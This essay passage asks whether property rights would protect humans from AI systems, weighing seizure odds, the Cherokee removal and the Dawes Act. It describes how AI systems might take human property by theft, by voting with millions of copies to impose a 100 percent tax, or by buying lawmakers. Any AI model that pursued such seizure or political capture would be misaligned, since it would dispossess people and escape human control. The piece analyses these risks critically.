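Assadi's argument can be turned into a rough calculation. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. If the AI owners took everything, they would go from 1 − h to the whole, but they might also start a collapse in which they lost it all. If taking human property adds a probability p of that collapse, the AI owners gain on average only when

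$$1-p > 1-h$$

which means when p is less than h. If people own half of all wealth, the AI owners gain as a group unless the added risk is above 50 percent. If people own 5 percent, a risk above 5 percent is enough to make the seizure a bad bet. And if fighting destroyed a twentieth of all wealth, there would be nothing to gain even without any risk of collapse.

Dilution may therefore make people's remaining property safer. British landowners were in a somewhat similar position by 1867, when their farm rents had fallen to 5 percent of national income. Parliament later taxed them heavily but never confiscated their estates.

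The calculation treats AI owners as one group, but a single thief could gain far more relative to its wealth. An AI system with 1 percent of all wealth that took the human 5 percent would have six times as much as before. It would gain on average even if it had an 83 percent chance of losing everything. Other AI owners would have to stop it, because the theft would put their property at risk and give them nothing.

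Among many AI systems, at least one may seize something even if each is unlikely to. Filan imagines that each system has a 0.5 percent chance of doing so, and that one seizure makes the next more likely. If a hundred systems decided independently, the chance of a first seizure would be about 39 percent. Assadi finds the possibility of such a chain reaction "somewhat concerning" and hopes that AI systems would police one another.

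A small share can also contain what the stronger side wants. If people's last 5 percent were land where AI systems wanted to build power stations, it would be worth more to the AI systems than its market price. The calculation also assumes that taking human property would raise the risk to other owners. If everyone believed that only people's property would be seized, p would be close to zero and no share would be small enough to be safe.

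### The Cherokee

The Cherokee of the American South-East are a good test of that assumption, because they had spent decades adopting the property system of the society that dispossessed them. In a 1791 treaty, the United States guaranteed them all the land they had not ceded and promised tools to help them become farmers and herders. By the late 1820s they had courts, written laws, a constitution modelled partly on the American one and a bilingual newspaper. The nation held the land in common, while families owned their houses and fields. An 1835 census counted about 16,500 Cherokee in the region. The richest ran plantations and, like their white neighbours, enslaved Black people, nearly 1,600 in all.

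Georgia wanted the Cherokee land, especially after prospectors found gold there in the late 1820s. From June 1830 the state treated Cherokee laws as void on the territory it claimed. It also barred Cherokee from testifying against white people in its courts, so a Cherokee farmer who saw a white man steal his cattle could not give evidence against him. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed President Andrew Jackson to offer tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97.

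Georgia then sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years of hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia*, on 3 March 1832, the Supreme Court ruled that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until January 1833. Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and the Court had ended its term without issuing an order that required him to. Truman, by contrast, gave up the steel mills the same day he lost the steel case in the same court in 1952.

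Georgia surveyed the Cherokee land and, in the autumn of 1832, began giving it away to white citizens by lottery in 160-acre farms and 40-acre gold lots. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without their government's authority, signed a treaty that gave up the nation's eastern lands for $5 million and territory in the West. Most of the nation protested, but the Senate ratified the treaty by 31 votes to 15, exactly the two-thirds majority it needed. In May 1838 soldiers began forcing families out of their homes and into camps. The government removed roughly 16,000 people, of whom about 4,000 are usually thought to have died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards, though the records are poor and estimates vary widely.

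Rajan and Zingales argue that productive owners are easier to defend. Cherokee farmers were productive, but that did not protect them from settlers who wanted their fields and could also farm.

### Why other owners were not alarmed

The Cherokee removal did not make white Americans fear losing their own farms. In 1836, the year the Senate ratified the removal treaty, the federal government sold about 20 million acres of public land, more than in any earlier year. A financial panic followed in 1837, but historians trace it to banking and credit, not to worries about land titles.

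The law already treated Cherokee land differently from settlers' land. In 1823 the Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native Americans had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government. A settler's deed was a different kind of claim, which usually went back to a government that had acquired the land from Native people. Taking more Native land therefore did not cast doubt on settlers' deeds, and in Georgia it gave new deeds to thousands of people who won the land by lottery.

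Other Native nations had the most reason to fear they would be next, and the government also removed the Choctaw, Creek, Chickasaw and most of the Seminole. Fear spread among Native people but hardly at all among white Americans. The Cherokee were about 0.1 percent of the country's population. If they held a similar share of its wealth, then by the calculation above, seizing their property would have been a bad bargain if it created even a 0.1 percent risk to everyone else's. White Americans evidently thought the risk was lower than that, and they were right.

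Assadi regards the Cherokee removal as a mistake even from the point of view of those who took the land. He contrasts Jackson with Thomas Jefferson, who had wanted Native nations to take up modern farming and then give up most of the land they no longer needed, since farming requires much less land than hunting. Assadi thinks this was working with the Cherokee until settlers invaded their land, the government failed to stop them and Jackson broke its promises. Nations further west then had good reason to distrust any American offer, which made the later wars longer and more expensive.

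The Seminole resisted removal from Florida in a war that lasted from 1835 to 1842. About 1,500 American soldiers died, mostly from disease, and the war cost at least $30 million, six times what the government had agreed to pay the Cherokee. Soldiers and taxpayers bore these losses, while the lottery winners kept the farms. Similarly, the AI systems that gained from a seizure might not be the ones that bore its consequences.

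Assadi blames the policy partly on racism and says that an AI system that saw people as Jackson saw Native Americans would be dangerous even with property rights. His argument therefore depends on AI owners being more clear-sighted than the American voters who elected Jackson twice. They may be, but property rights would not make them so. Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would have taken most of the land. In the interview he guesses that modern farming would have needed perhaps a tenth of it.

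The case also weakens his hope that sharing a legal system for years would protect people. The Cherokee had dealt with the United States by treaty for more than forty years. They had won in its Supreme Court, and many had adopted its religion and way of farming. The difference between people and AI systems will probably be at least as easy to see as the racial line Georgia drew.

### Losing land with a deed in hand

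Half a century later, Congress gave many Native Americans something closer to ordinary private property, and they lost most of their remaining land. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into individual farms, typically 160 acres for the head of a family, and opened much of what was left to settlers. Many reformers believed that a personal deed would protect a family better than a treaty with its tribe. Congress at first exempted the Cherokee, by then living in what is now Oklahoma, but extended the policy to them and their neighbours in 1898.

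Native Americans lost 65 percent of their land between 1887 and 1934, when Congress ended the allotment policy. Their holdings fell from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Tribes lost about 60 million acres that the government declared "surplus" to their needs. Individual owners lost roughly another 27 million after they received full title, because they could then sell the land, mortgage it or forfeit it for unpaid taxes. Some lost their land because they were cheated, and others because they were poor. This history is a good argument for the proposal by Growiec and colleagues to make citizens' shares in an AI economy impossible to transfer.

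Most of this loss was lawful. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could override treaty promises about tribal land and that judges would not question its motives.

### Taxes and votes

AI systems that owned property could take human property by the same lawful means if they controlled the legislature. About 155 million Americans voted in the 2024 presidential election. Forethought estimates that a single company could one day run millions or even billions of AI copies. If each copy had a vote, AI systems could win most elections and then set a 100 percent tax on whatever humans owned. This need not break any rule protecting the AI systems' own property, especially if the tax applied only to assets held mostly by humans.

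Salib and Goldstein doubt that AI systems need political rights. Foreign companies and immigrants own property in countries where they cannot vote, and governments seldom tax them so heavily that trade with them stops. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should vote, but denying AI systems the right to copy themselves would at least stop them from adding voters at will.

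AI systems that owned property but could not vote would have to trust a human legislature not to tax away what they had earned. The Cherokee could not vote in Georgia either. If AI systems concluded from their case that property is insecure without votes, they would have a reason to seek power over the legislature before accepting its promises. They could also get the laws they wanted without votes, as Latin America's landowners did, by spending money on lawmakers. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to buy political influence, but officials who relied on AI advice might find such a ban hard to enforce.

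### Why animals own nothing

People already share the world with many animals that own no property. People clear forests for farmland without paying the animals that live there, and no landowner worries that his own field will be taken next. If AI systems came to see people as people see pigs, they might never develop the fear that Assadi relies on.

Assadi, following the writer Katja Grace, replies that the main reason people do not trade with animals is that they cannot communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. People understand contracts, so AI systems could make deals with them. Filan answers that AI systems might cooperate in ways people could not follow, so that human contracts would seem as crude to them as an ant's signals seem to us. Assadi doubts that this would exclude people altogether, since an ice cream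 seller can sell ice cream without understanding Amazon's corporate structure.

Filan then points out that a pig seems to understand well enough that it does not want to die, and people kill it anyway. Assadi says animals do not respect such a rule themselves, whereas people could respect the property of AI systems. He adds that most people have never thought about how a more powerful successor might treat them, but AI systems would know newer models were coming and behave more carefully.

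By Assadi's reasoning, people who work on the risks of AI should be unusually keen to set a good precedent, because they already think about what a more capable mind might do to a less capable one. Filan's impression is that vegetarianism is more common among them than in the general population, but that most of them are still not vegetarian.
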